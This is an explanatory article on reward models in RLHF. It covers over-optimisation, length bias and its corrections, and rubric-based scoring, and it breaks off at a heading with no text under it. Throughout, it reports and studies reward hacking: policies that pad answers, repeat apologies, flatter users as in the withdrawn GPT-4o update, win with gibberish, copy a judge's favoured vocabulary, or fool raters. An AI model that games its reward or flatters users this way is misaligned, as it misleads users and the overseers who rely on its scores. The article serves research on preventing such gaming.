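# Constraining learned evaluators: length penalties, separate predictors of human judgement, and modular scoring

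## What is a learned evaluator, and why constrain it?

A learned evaluator is a model that developers train on human judgements and then use to score, or report on, the work of another AI system. The most common kind is the reward model, which takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number. Chatbot developers use that number as the reward when they train the policy, the model that writes the answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

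Developers need learned evaluators because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or tactful answer, and human raters are too slow and expensive to grade every answer that a training run produces. The evaluator grades answers in their place. But the score that training optimises (the proxy reward) can diverge from the quality people want. Gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave that quality unchanged or make it worse. Researchers have tried to prevent gaming by restricting the evaluator's form.

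### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models still follow the method OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Each ranking gave one comparison for every pair of answers, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons. The reward model was a language model modified to output a single number instead of text.

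A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the scores to the labellers' choices. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Say A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, $e^{-1.5}$ is about 0.22, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/1.22, or 82 per cent. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller really made. If the labeller chose A, this loss is 0.20 and the scores hardly move. If the labeller chose B, it is 1.70, and training pushes the two scores towards each other.

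Only the difference between two scores matters. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same 82 per cent, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A score of 2.0 therefore means only that the answer should beat one with a lower score, not that it is good. The data barely constrain the score of an answer unlike any the labellers compared.

On ordinary answers, the method works about as well as one could ask. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data 72.4 per cent of the time, about as often as those labellers agreed with one another (72.6 per cent). For labellers who had not supplied training data, the models were right 69.6 per cent of the time.

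### Training a policy against the score

Once the reward model exists, people no longer judge the answers during training. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over many thousands of prompts.

Developers usually add a term that keeps the policy near its starting point. The quantity that training maximises is then

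$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from. If training has made some answer twenty times as likely as it was, the logarithm is about 3.0, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the answer loses 0.3 points. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. Most RLHF implementations in 2026 still include it, according to Lambert, though *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects, among them GLM-4.5 and Olmo, leave it out.

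Best-of-$n$ sampling is a cruder way to optimise against a score. It draws $n$ answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. It changes no weights, but it applies the same kind of optimisation pressure as training, and researchers like it because it takes little compute to study.

### Why agreement on ordinary answers is not enough

A toy case, with a set-up from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), shows what goes wrong. A model can give only three answers to a prompt: two common ones, each 49 per cent of the time, and a rare one, 2 per cent of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, so the rare answer is the worst. The reward is 60 per cent true acceptability and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature. Suppose the feature is a rhetorical flourish, worth 1 in the rare answer and 0 in the others. The scores are then 0.54, 0.36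 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest.

This reward model would pass a check on the model's ordinary output, because it ranks the two common answers correctly and its correlation with true acceptability is about 0.8. When the model is trained against it under a KL penalty, the best policy is the original one with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation.

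| | Share of the rare answer | Average score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| $\beta = 0.02$ | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The score rises throughout. True acceptability also rises while training mostly moves probability from the mediocre common answer to the good one, but it falls well below its starting value once the rare answer dominates. The reward model is the same in every row, and only the answers it scores change. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls such errors "decision-dependent" because optimisation determines where the reward model must extrapolate.

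Many errors in a reward model do not lower the quality of the policy's answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the limiting case of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks them all correctly, and no amount of optimisation can exploit the error. Random noise is only a little worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out what happens when the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of any gain in score is real, so quality rises less than the score but never falls. Quality falls only if the errors grow in the direction that training pushes the policy. The paper's example is length. If the longer answer was the better one throughout the training data, the reward model may keep giving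 higher scores to longer answers indefinitely, and the policy will lengthen its answers past the point where extra words help.

Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Lambert stresses that an over-optimised policy does get higher proxy rewards, on new prompts as well as old, but the proxy reward was the wrong measure.

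*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy produced apologies persistently until training collapsed. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that a reward model at the top of a public ranking scored optimised gibberish above good reference answers, although it scored random strings low. An evaluator can also be gamed without changing the policy's weights. Wahi cites a production system in which the judge was a language model that checked whether an answer met each criterion. A revised prompt that adopted the vocabulary the judge rewarded raised the pass rate on one criterion from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

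The problem has also affected the public. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company wrote that its changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

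### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the first systematic measurements in 2022. Tracking true quality throughout training would have taken far too many human labels, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised against the proxies while recording the gold score.

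The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $a$ is roughly the early gain per unit of distance, and $b$ sets how fast that gain shrinks. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, and past $d = a/b$ the optimised policy is worse than the one it started from. The researchers chose this curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies were barely better than chance.

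In these experiments, the popular KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the size of the penalty. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings, and Lambert still writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance. Newer evidence tends to support Gao's result. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained against a judge that did not reason before scoring gamed it severely, and penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 made no real difference.

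More human data is the obvious remedy, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) estimates how much it helps. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the best of that many random draws from a bell curve lies only about $\sqrt{2 \log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average. In the most favourable version of the paper's model, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on improvement from about 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2. In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies, the square root of the logarithm fitted the results closely. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies, and a straight line fitted far worse. The distance a policy can safely move, measured in KL divergence, should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number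 of comparisons. However, the labels came from a model, and the optimisation worked by selecting and reweighting sampled answers, so the law still needs to be tested with human labels and a policy in training.

Fresh data also has diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the same amount of optimisation into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add a gain proportional to $\log k$. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports later work in which retraining on updated feedback slowed over-optimisation, but by less with each round. Larger reward models also help. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared several sizes and found that policies exploited a 7-billion-parameter reward model by writing longer answers, whereas answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

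Accuracy on a benchmark of human preferences is a poor guide to which evaluators will hold up when a policy is trained against them. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, trained one policy against each of two judges that scored 87.9 and 88.5 per cent on the same benchmark. The policy trained against the higher-scoring judge collapsed, while the other kept improving. The higher-scoring judge had more often chosen the right answer for a bad reason, such as the answer's bullet points. Across the handful of judges they tried, benchmark accuracy correlated only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the resulting policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, similarly finds that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training, and that it is more informative about best-of-$n$ sampling. Part of the explanation may be that accuracy counts every wrong ranking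 equally, although some mistakes are harmless to training and a few even help it, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out.

All these experiments use a gold model in place of people, so they cannot show where people's judgements differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and cite the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it were grasping a ball. The raters were fooled, so an evaluator that copied them perfectly would also have rewarded the hand.

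### Restricting the evaluator

More data, larger models and tight constraints on the policy still let the evaluator take whatever form best fits the human judgements. The alternative is to limit that form, and proposals for doing so fall into five kinds.

Length and complexity penalties deduct for the size of either the answer or the evaluator. Separate criteria replace the single overall judgement with a rubric, a list of weighted requirements that a judge checks one by one. Other designs train a separate model to predict human judgement and keep it outside the evaluator, so that one network does not do both jobs. Restricted questions limit the evaluator to a narrow range of queries. Hidden information means withholding some of the evidence from the evaluator or passing it through a deliberately narrow channel. Some of these methods are everyday engineering for chatbots, while others come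 from theoretical work on the harder worry that training on human judgements may produce a human simulator, an evaluator that reports what a person would believe rather than what is true.

The phrase "length penalty" has two unrelated meanings. One is a response-length penalty, which lowers the reward for longer answers. In its simplest form, the reward becomes $r(x,y) - \lambda |y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of words and $\lambda$ is the penalty per word. At 0.002 points per word, a 500-word answer with a raw score of 2.0 drops to 1.0 and a 200-word answer with a raw score of 1.7 drops to 1.3, so the shorter answer gets the higher reward. This penalty changes the reward that the policy receives but leaves the evaluator unchanged.

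A complexity penalty is a charge on the evaluator's own description. Developers would apply it earlier, while the evaluator is still in training, by minimising

$$\text{prediction loss} + \lambda \, L(\text{evaluator})$$

where $L$ is the length of the shortest description of the evaluator in some chosen language, such as the number of bits in a program that computes it. Of two evaluators that fit the human judgements equally well, training would then favour the one with the shorter description. The length of the answers plays no part in this. An evaluator with a very short description can still give top marks to a rambling answer, and one with an enormous description can mark it down for every superfluous word.

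## Do length penalties stop reward models from favouring long answers?

Length bias is a reward model's tendency to score longer answers higher even when the extra words don't improve them. A length penalty can cancel this bias in the policy's reward, but only if it roughly matches the bias in size and shape, and developers know neither in advance. Retraining the reward model has worked better in most comparisons, but it can overcorrect. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found in *One Bias After Another* (2026) that several leading public reward models now give correct answers lower scores for being long.

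### Where the preference comes from

People pick the longer of two answers somewhat more often than the shorter. The preferred answer was the longer one in 66 per cent of the test pairs in *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which came from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The figure was 58 per cent in the Anthropic data used in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026). *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also reports a consistent but modest preference for longer answers, and finds that length alone cannot separate preferred answers from rejected ones.

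Reward models turn the modest slant towards longer answers into a strong one. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on WebGPT, a set of human judgements of long answers to open questions. It scored the preferred answer higher only 61.5 per cent of the time, yet its scores correlated with answer length at 0.72.

Reward models can easily learn to favour longer answers, and always choosing the longer answer can be about as accurate as using a trained model. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, trained six reward models on OpenAssistant data. Choosing the longer answer would have been right for 59.8 per cent of their test set. The six models scored between 56 and 64 per cent, and three did worse than the length rule. The researchers then replaced each question with an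 empty placeholder or a question from another conversation. Accuracy hardly changed, and the models ranked at least 85 per cent of pairs the same way as before. This alone does not prove length bias, because good writing can be partly recognised without the question. But scores also rose almost linearly with length, whichever question came with the answer.

### How much of the early gain was length

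In 2023 Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies on WebGPT, on technical questions from Stack Exchange and on synthetic dialogues. Training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on the technical questions and from 59 to 94 in the dialogues. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

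They sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and measured how much the score rose within each bucket, where length could not explain the rise. Gains within buckets made up 2 per cent of the total gain on WebGPT, 27 per cent on the dialogues and 53 per cent on the technical questions. The rest came from answers moving into buckets for longer answers. The technical answers were already close to the length limit before training, which left less room to raise their scores by lengthening them.

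Then they threw the reward model away and rewarded length alone, using

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length and $L$ a target between 120 and 250 tokens. The reward is highest when the answer hits the target. Language models standing in for human judges compared the results with the policy before training. The policies trained on length won 56 per cent of comparisons on WebGPT, 64 per cent in the dialogues and 59 per cent on the technical questions. The policies trained on real reward models won 58, 63 and 58 per cent.

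The judges may also have favoured longer answers, but that cannot fully explain the result. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the untrained WebGPT policy, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 per cent of the time, whereas the length-trained policy won 56 per cent with 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains the difference. It discourages repetitive padding, so a policy that has to write more may have to add new content. If so, rewarding length improved the answers indirectly, and whatever else the reward model had learned added little.

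### Charging for every word

Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus 0.002 per word, and the policy can choose among three answers. A penalty per word changes their scores as follows.

| Answer | True quality | No penalty | Penalty of 0.002 | Penalty of 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 500 words | 0.70 | 1.70 | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| 10 words | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

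With no penalty, the 500-word answer scores highest. A penalty of 0.002 per word exactly cancels the bias and restores the right order. At 0.004, the 10-word stub scores highest, because the penalty for each word is larger than the amount that word added to the score.

In this example the best answer wins at any penalty between 0.001 and about 0.0038, but a policy in training can choose from far more than three answers. If the penalty is 0.003, each word it cuts adds 0.001 points, and it will keep cutting until removing another word would lose more than that in quality. If the penalty is 0.001, it will pad its answers in the same way. The right penalty also changes. *ODIN* points out that the relation between score and length can keep changing during training, because the policy's answers change.

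Plain penalties accordingly give weak results. Singhal and colleagues added $(1 - |y|/N)\,\sigma$ to the reward, where $N$ is a length they did not want the policy to exceed and $\sigma$ is the recent spread of the scores. On WebGPT and the technical questions, training with the penalty did not raise the reward. In the dialogues, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, still longer than the 59 tokens before training. The policy trained with it won 44 per cent of comparisons with the policy trained without it. The policy before training won 37 per cent against the same opponent, so the penalty removed roughly half of the improvement from training.

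*ODIN* reports better results with a fixed penalty per word, which the researchers tuned by hand. At a given length, policies trained with it scored higher than those trained without a penalty, but lower than policies whose reward model had the correction built in. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested a penalty over repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Neither the penalty nor a length term inside the DPO objective shortened the answers by much.

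### Taking length out of the reward model

ODIN has two heads, final layers that each turn the reward model's internal representation of the text into a score. During training their sum, $r_Q + r_L$, has to predict the human choices in the usual Bradley-Terry way, while an extra loss separates their jobs:

$$\left|\rho(r_Q, |y|)\right| - \rho(r_L, |y|)$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. Minimising the first term drives the quality head's correlation with length towards zero, and minimising the second drives the length head's towards one. A further term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles, so that they use different directions in the representation. While the reward model is being trained, the length head can account for the choices that length explains, leaving the quality head to account for the rest. Developers then discard the length head and train the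 policy on $r_Q$ alone.

With a 7-billion-parameter model and about 22,000 comparisons, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy in predicting human choices fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent. Chen and colleagues also asked eight students to compare policies whose answers had similar average lengths. The students preferred the ODIN-trained policies to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty, and the margin was wider for longer answers.

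ODIN still favoured longer answers even when its scores had zero correlation with length. On pairs where people had preferred the shorter answer, it was right 45.4 per cent of the time, which was better than the ordinary model's 39.3 per cent but worse than guessing. This is probably because ODIN computes the correlation across answers to many different questions, so it can be zero while the model still favours the longer of two answers to the same question. Comparisons between answers to the same question are the ones that steer a policy. Fein and colleagues make a similar criticism of length corrections that rely on pooled statistics.

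Zhao and colleagues object instead to the assumption that the bias is linear in length. Their method first trains an ordinary reward model without correcting its bias. A second, much smaller network is then given only the length of each answer and learns to predict the reward model's score. The curve it learns represents the bias, as far as length alone can reveal it. In the last stage, the reward model trains on human choices again, with an added loss that penalises any correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The two networks alternate, training for eight steps each, so that the small one can adjust as the bias changes.

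The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, sometimes dipping slightly. A constant penalty per word therefore penalises long answers too much. If the bias in the earlier example were 0.002 points per word for the first 100 words and zero after that, the 200-word and 500-word answers would each gain 0.2 points, but a penalty of 0.002 points per word would deduct 0.4 from the first and 1.0 from the second.

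Zhao and colleagues compared four reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. They used each to pick the best of eight answers and, separately, to relabel 8,000 pairs for DPO. The win rates below are against the starting policy, judged by GPT-4 and statistically adjusted for GPT-4's length bias.

| Reward model | Accuracy, longer answer preferred | Accuracy, shorter answer preferred | Best of 8: win rate (tokens) | DPO: win rate (tokens) |
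|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% (148) | 58.6% (254) |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% (144) | 57.7% (227) |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% (115) | 58.9% (244) |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% (125) | 62.2% (174) |

The plain penalty barely changed anything. The fitted curve did best on both win rates, and it also came first with Gemma2-9B, though its lead under DPO was smaller. These are mild tests, because the researchers avoided full reinforcement learning due to the resources it requires, and picking the best of eight answers applies little optimisation pressure compared with a long training run. It is still unknown whether a policy could exploit some remaining length bias in the corrected model.

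Editing the answers is a more direct approach than adjusting correlations. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) took 50,000 pairs from a public preference dataset, choosing ones where the preferred answer was clearly longer. GPT-4o-mini then produced some rewrites that changed only the length, by adding or cutting filler and repetition, and others that changed only the content, for instance by dropping a necessary detail or swapping one fact for another.

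The first kind of rewrite tests for length bias. When a reward model scores a long answer A above a short answer B, the researchers cut A to B's length without changing its content and score the pair again. If B now scores higher, A originally won because of its length. Among pairs whose longer answer had originally won, 47.4 per cent were length-biased by this test. Each reversal became a new training example in which B beats the shortened A. The second kind of rewrite supplied examples in which an answer beats a damaged version of itself of the same length. The two kinds of rewrite produced about 412,000 comparisons in total.

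Retraining a 3-billion-parameter reward model on these comparisons raised its accuracy on cases where people had preferred a much shorter answer from 24.9 to 49.3 per cent, which is still about what guessing would score. On RewardBench, a general test where guessing scores 50 per cent, the model went from 48.6 to 50.6. Yet training a policy against the retrained model instead of the original raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat from 19.0 to 37.2 per cent and shortened its answers by almost half. Brevity alone cannot explain the gain, because a policy trained with the researchers' own version of ODIN wrote answers about as short and won only 12.2 per cent.

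It is odd that a reward model with near-chance benchmark accuracy trained a policy so well. Lai and colleagues' comparison of two judges showed that benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to training value, but a gap this wide needs replication with a stronger reward model. The labels are also a weakness, because the researchers set aside the original preference labels and relied on a reward model's verdict that B beats the shortened A.

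Cai and colleagues tried to train reward models to recognise length rather than ignore it. Their ordinary reward models gave long answers high scores, but correctly picked which of two answers obeyed an instruction such as "150 words or less" only about half the time. Adding such instructions to ordinary comparisons trained the models to check the limit, but made them worse at judging content.

So the researchers held the answer fixed and varied the question. Suppose the preferred answer has 180 words and the rejected one 120. The preferred answer should score higher for the original question than for the same question with a limit of 150 words, which it breaks. The rejected answer should score higher for the question with the limit, which it meets, than for the original question. If $x$ is the original question, $x_1$ and $x_2$ the versions with limits, and $y_w$ and $y_l$ the preferred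 and rejected answers, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x_1,y_w)\big)-\lambda\log\sigma\big(r(x_2,y_l)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second comparison. The same answer stands on both sides of each comparison, so a general taste for long answers cannot settle it. The human preference comes in indirectly, since the loss pushes the preferred answer's score for the original question up and the rejected answer's down. The first comparison is common sense. The second is less so, because an answer does not obviously get better when someone adds a limit that it already met. Cai and colleagues nevertheless report that the method improved both the judging of content and the following of length instructions, across several models and datasets, and that it carried over to DPO.

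### When a longer answer is better

Length is often relevant to the quality of an answer, but all of this assumes that it is noise. Someone who asks for a thorough explanation wants more words than someone who asks for a date, and a reward model that ignores length altogether will not capture that difference. Zhao and colleagues concede that people often favour detailed answers, and sometimes ask for them, so the correct correlation between length and reward may not be zero.

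Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, built a reward model around this objection. Like ODIN, it has a quality head and a length head. It keeps both, and a third head reads the question and decides how much the length score should count:

$$r(x,y) = r_Q(x,y) + p(x)\,r_L(x,y)$$

$p(x)$ should be large for a question like "Explain to me like I'm five" and close to zero for a question about what makes garlic spicy. The extra heads add less than 1 per cent to the time needed to score an answer.

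Bu and colleagues tested this design on WebGPT with a 7-billion-parameter model. They compared it with ODIN and with length balancing, which adjusts the training data so that longer answers are not preferred more often than shorter ones. They called a pair of answers length-sensitive if people had preferred the longer one, and length-neutral otherwise.

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors, length-neutral pairs | Errors, length-sensitive pairs |
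|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Length balancing | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| Adaptive length term | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Bu and colleagues interpret the last column as over-correction, because balancing and ODIN more than doubled the errors on pairs where length mattered. But their split includes every pair in which the longer answer won, even those where the rater preferred it only for its length. Zhao and colleagues make this objection more generally. Always choosing the longer answer would score 100 per cent on such pairs regardless of what the answers said, so any model that gives up this rule must lose accuracy there.

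The trained policies are better evidence than agreement with human labels, which cannot settle the dispute because the labels reflect both a sensible preference for detail and a careless preference for length. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of a policy trained on the ordinary reward model. The policy trained on balanced data shortened its answers from 198 tokens to 125, and won 25 per cent of comparisons while losing 45. ODIN's policy won 30 per cent and lost 22 on length-neutral questions, but won 26 and lost 40 on length-sensitive ones. The adaptive policy won more often than it lost on both kinds of question, with answers averaging 228 tokens against the ordinary policy's 261. If GPT-4o favours long answers, that would improve the ordinary policy's results against ODIN's, but it could not explain why the adaptive policy did better than the ordinary one with shorter answers.

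Complete decorrelation therefore looks like the wrong target, and Fein and colleagues give another reason to think so. The scores of one leading reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, had a rank correlation of 0.27 with length across a general benchmark. By this usual measure the model favours long answers, but it penalised them in a controlled test.

### Over-correction

That test used grade-school mathematics, where a solution can be made longer without becoming less correct. For each problem, Fein and colleagues prepared a correct solution of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a padded version of the correct one of about 480. A reward model without length bias should rank the padded and unpadded correct solutions above the incorrect one equally often.

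None of the five reward models passed. An older model, built on DeBERTa in 2023, did no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones of ordinary length, but it often ranked the padded solution above the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite fault and ranked concise wrong answers above long right ones. As in the earlier example of the 10-word stub, the length penalty is too strong, but here it is part of the reward model and can't simply be turned down.

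The fix that Fein and colleagues propose works in either direction and needs no retraining. They run padded and concise versions of the same correct answers through the reward model and record its internal activations just before the final layer. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction $p$ that stands for verbosity. They then remove that component from the activations $h$ of every answer they score:

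$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

For the DeBERTa model, the correction reduced the rank correlation between score and length on the general benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it raised the correlation slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, which is the right direction for a model that had over-corrected. Average accuracy on that benchmark fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. When the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, the correction raised the share of correct picks from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. The correction therefore did little harm to accuracy, but it brought only a small gain in correct answers. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and quality is harder to measure in open-ended writing, where no one can hold correctness fixed.

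### Where the pressure goes next

After one bias is removed, the policy can still exploit the others. Suppose the reward model in the earlier example also adds 0.4 points for a confident tone. With the length bias cancelled, the careful 200-word answer scores 1.0, but an overconfident answer with a quality of 0.7 scores 1.1. The easy way to gain points is now to sound overconfident rather than to pad the answer.

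*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that we should expect this whenever a reward model relies on several correlated surface features that each carry some information about quality. It names sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to replace length. Fein and colleagues found that reward models respond to both. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models sided with the user between 24 and 63 per cent of the time.

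Developers can remove the effect of expressed confidence more easily than sycophancy. Subtracting a direction worked for confidence much as it did for length, and removing length, confidence and answer-order effects together lowered benchmark accuracy no more than removing length alone. Subtraction did not work for sycophancy, because every version that reduced agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right, or did some other damage. This is apparently because the model represents agreement and correctness along much the same direction.

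Policies may also exploit formatting when extra words no longer earn reward. Zhao and colleagues include numbered lists and tables among the features that reward models are known to overrate. But the length-correction experiments mostly report length, accuracy and win rates, so they do not show whether policies started adding bullet points instead. Abandoning the single overall score does not remove the incentive to write more either. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which answers also grew longer under rubrics. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and longer answers satisfied more of them.

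## Does scoring by separate criteria make a reward harder to game?

Modular scoring computes a reward by adding up a judge's verdicts on the separate criteria of a rubric. Policies game these rewards too. In the most detailed experiment so far, a panel of stronger judges rejected most of the new credit that a weak judge was giving policies by the end of training. A better judge greatly reduced the problem, but the answers still got worse in ways the rubric did not cover. The main benefit of separate criteria is that researchers can see which ones a policy is gaming, and sometimes fix them.

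### From criteria to a reward

If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and the judge's verdict $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it does not, the usual reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Dividing the weight of the criteria an answer meets by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a question with 20 criteria counts no more than one with seven. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, an answer that states the essential fact and avoids the pitfall but misses the other two earns 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. If the judge wrongly credits the important criterion as well, the reward rises to 0.90.

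Researchers were scoring rules separately before they used rubrics as rewards. In 2022, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind wrote 23 rules for a chatbot called Sparrow, such as not offering financial advice, and asked raters about one rule at a time (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). They trained one reward model to predict rule violations and others to predict which answer people preferred, then used both kinds to train the chatbot. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) instead had a language model judge simple propositions, such as whether an answer contains a short apology, and added a weighted sum of the results to an ordinary reward model's score (*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*). By mid-2025, rubrics could supply the whole reward, with a new rubric for every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7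 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions.

### Why developers turned to rubrics

A rubric shows why an answer scored well, which a reward model's single number does not, and it splits the judgement into narrower questions. Mu and colleagues observed that language models are more accurate at spotting something specific, such as an apology, than at rating an answer against a long policy. Narrow questions still need a capable judge, as the average accuracy of their graders ranged from 44 per cent for the smallest model to 94 per cent for the largest.

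Rubrics should also be easier to repair. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some human raters favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. Correcting a reward model that has learned such a preference often means collecting new labels, whereas a rubric may need only another line. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) made such a repair after its early policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. It added a requirement to every checklist, at the maximum weight, that the answer address the request directly and leave out irrelevant material.

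The first results for scoring by separate criteria were good. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with several kinds of reward and tested them on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. A policy scored 23.9 per cent when its judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 with no other guidance. The score rose to 31.7 per cent when the judge was given a reference answer, and to 32.0 per cent when it was given a rubric instead. The highest score, 35.9 per cent, came from a rubric written by a language model that could see the reference answer.

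These figures are weaker evidence for modular scoring than they look. In the rubric runs, the judge read all the criteria and then gave a single overall rating, which Gunjal and colleagues found generally worked better than adding up separate verdicts. They also used GPT-4o-mini both to judge responses during training and to grade the policies afterwards, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge could have scored well on the test by exploiting it again.

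### Checking the judge against a panel

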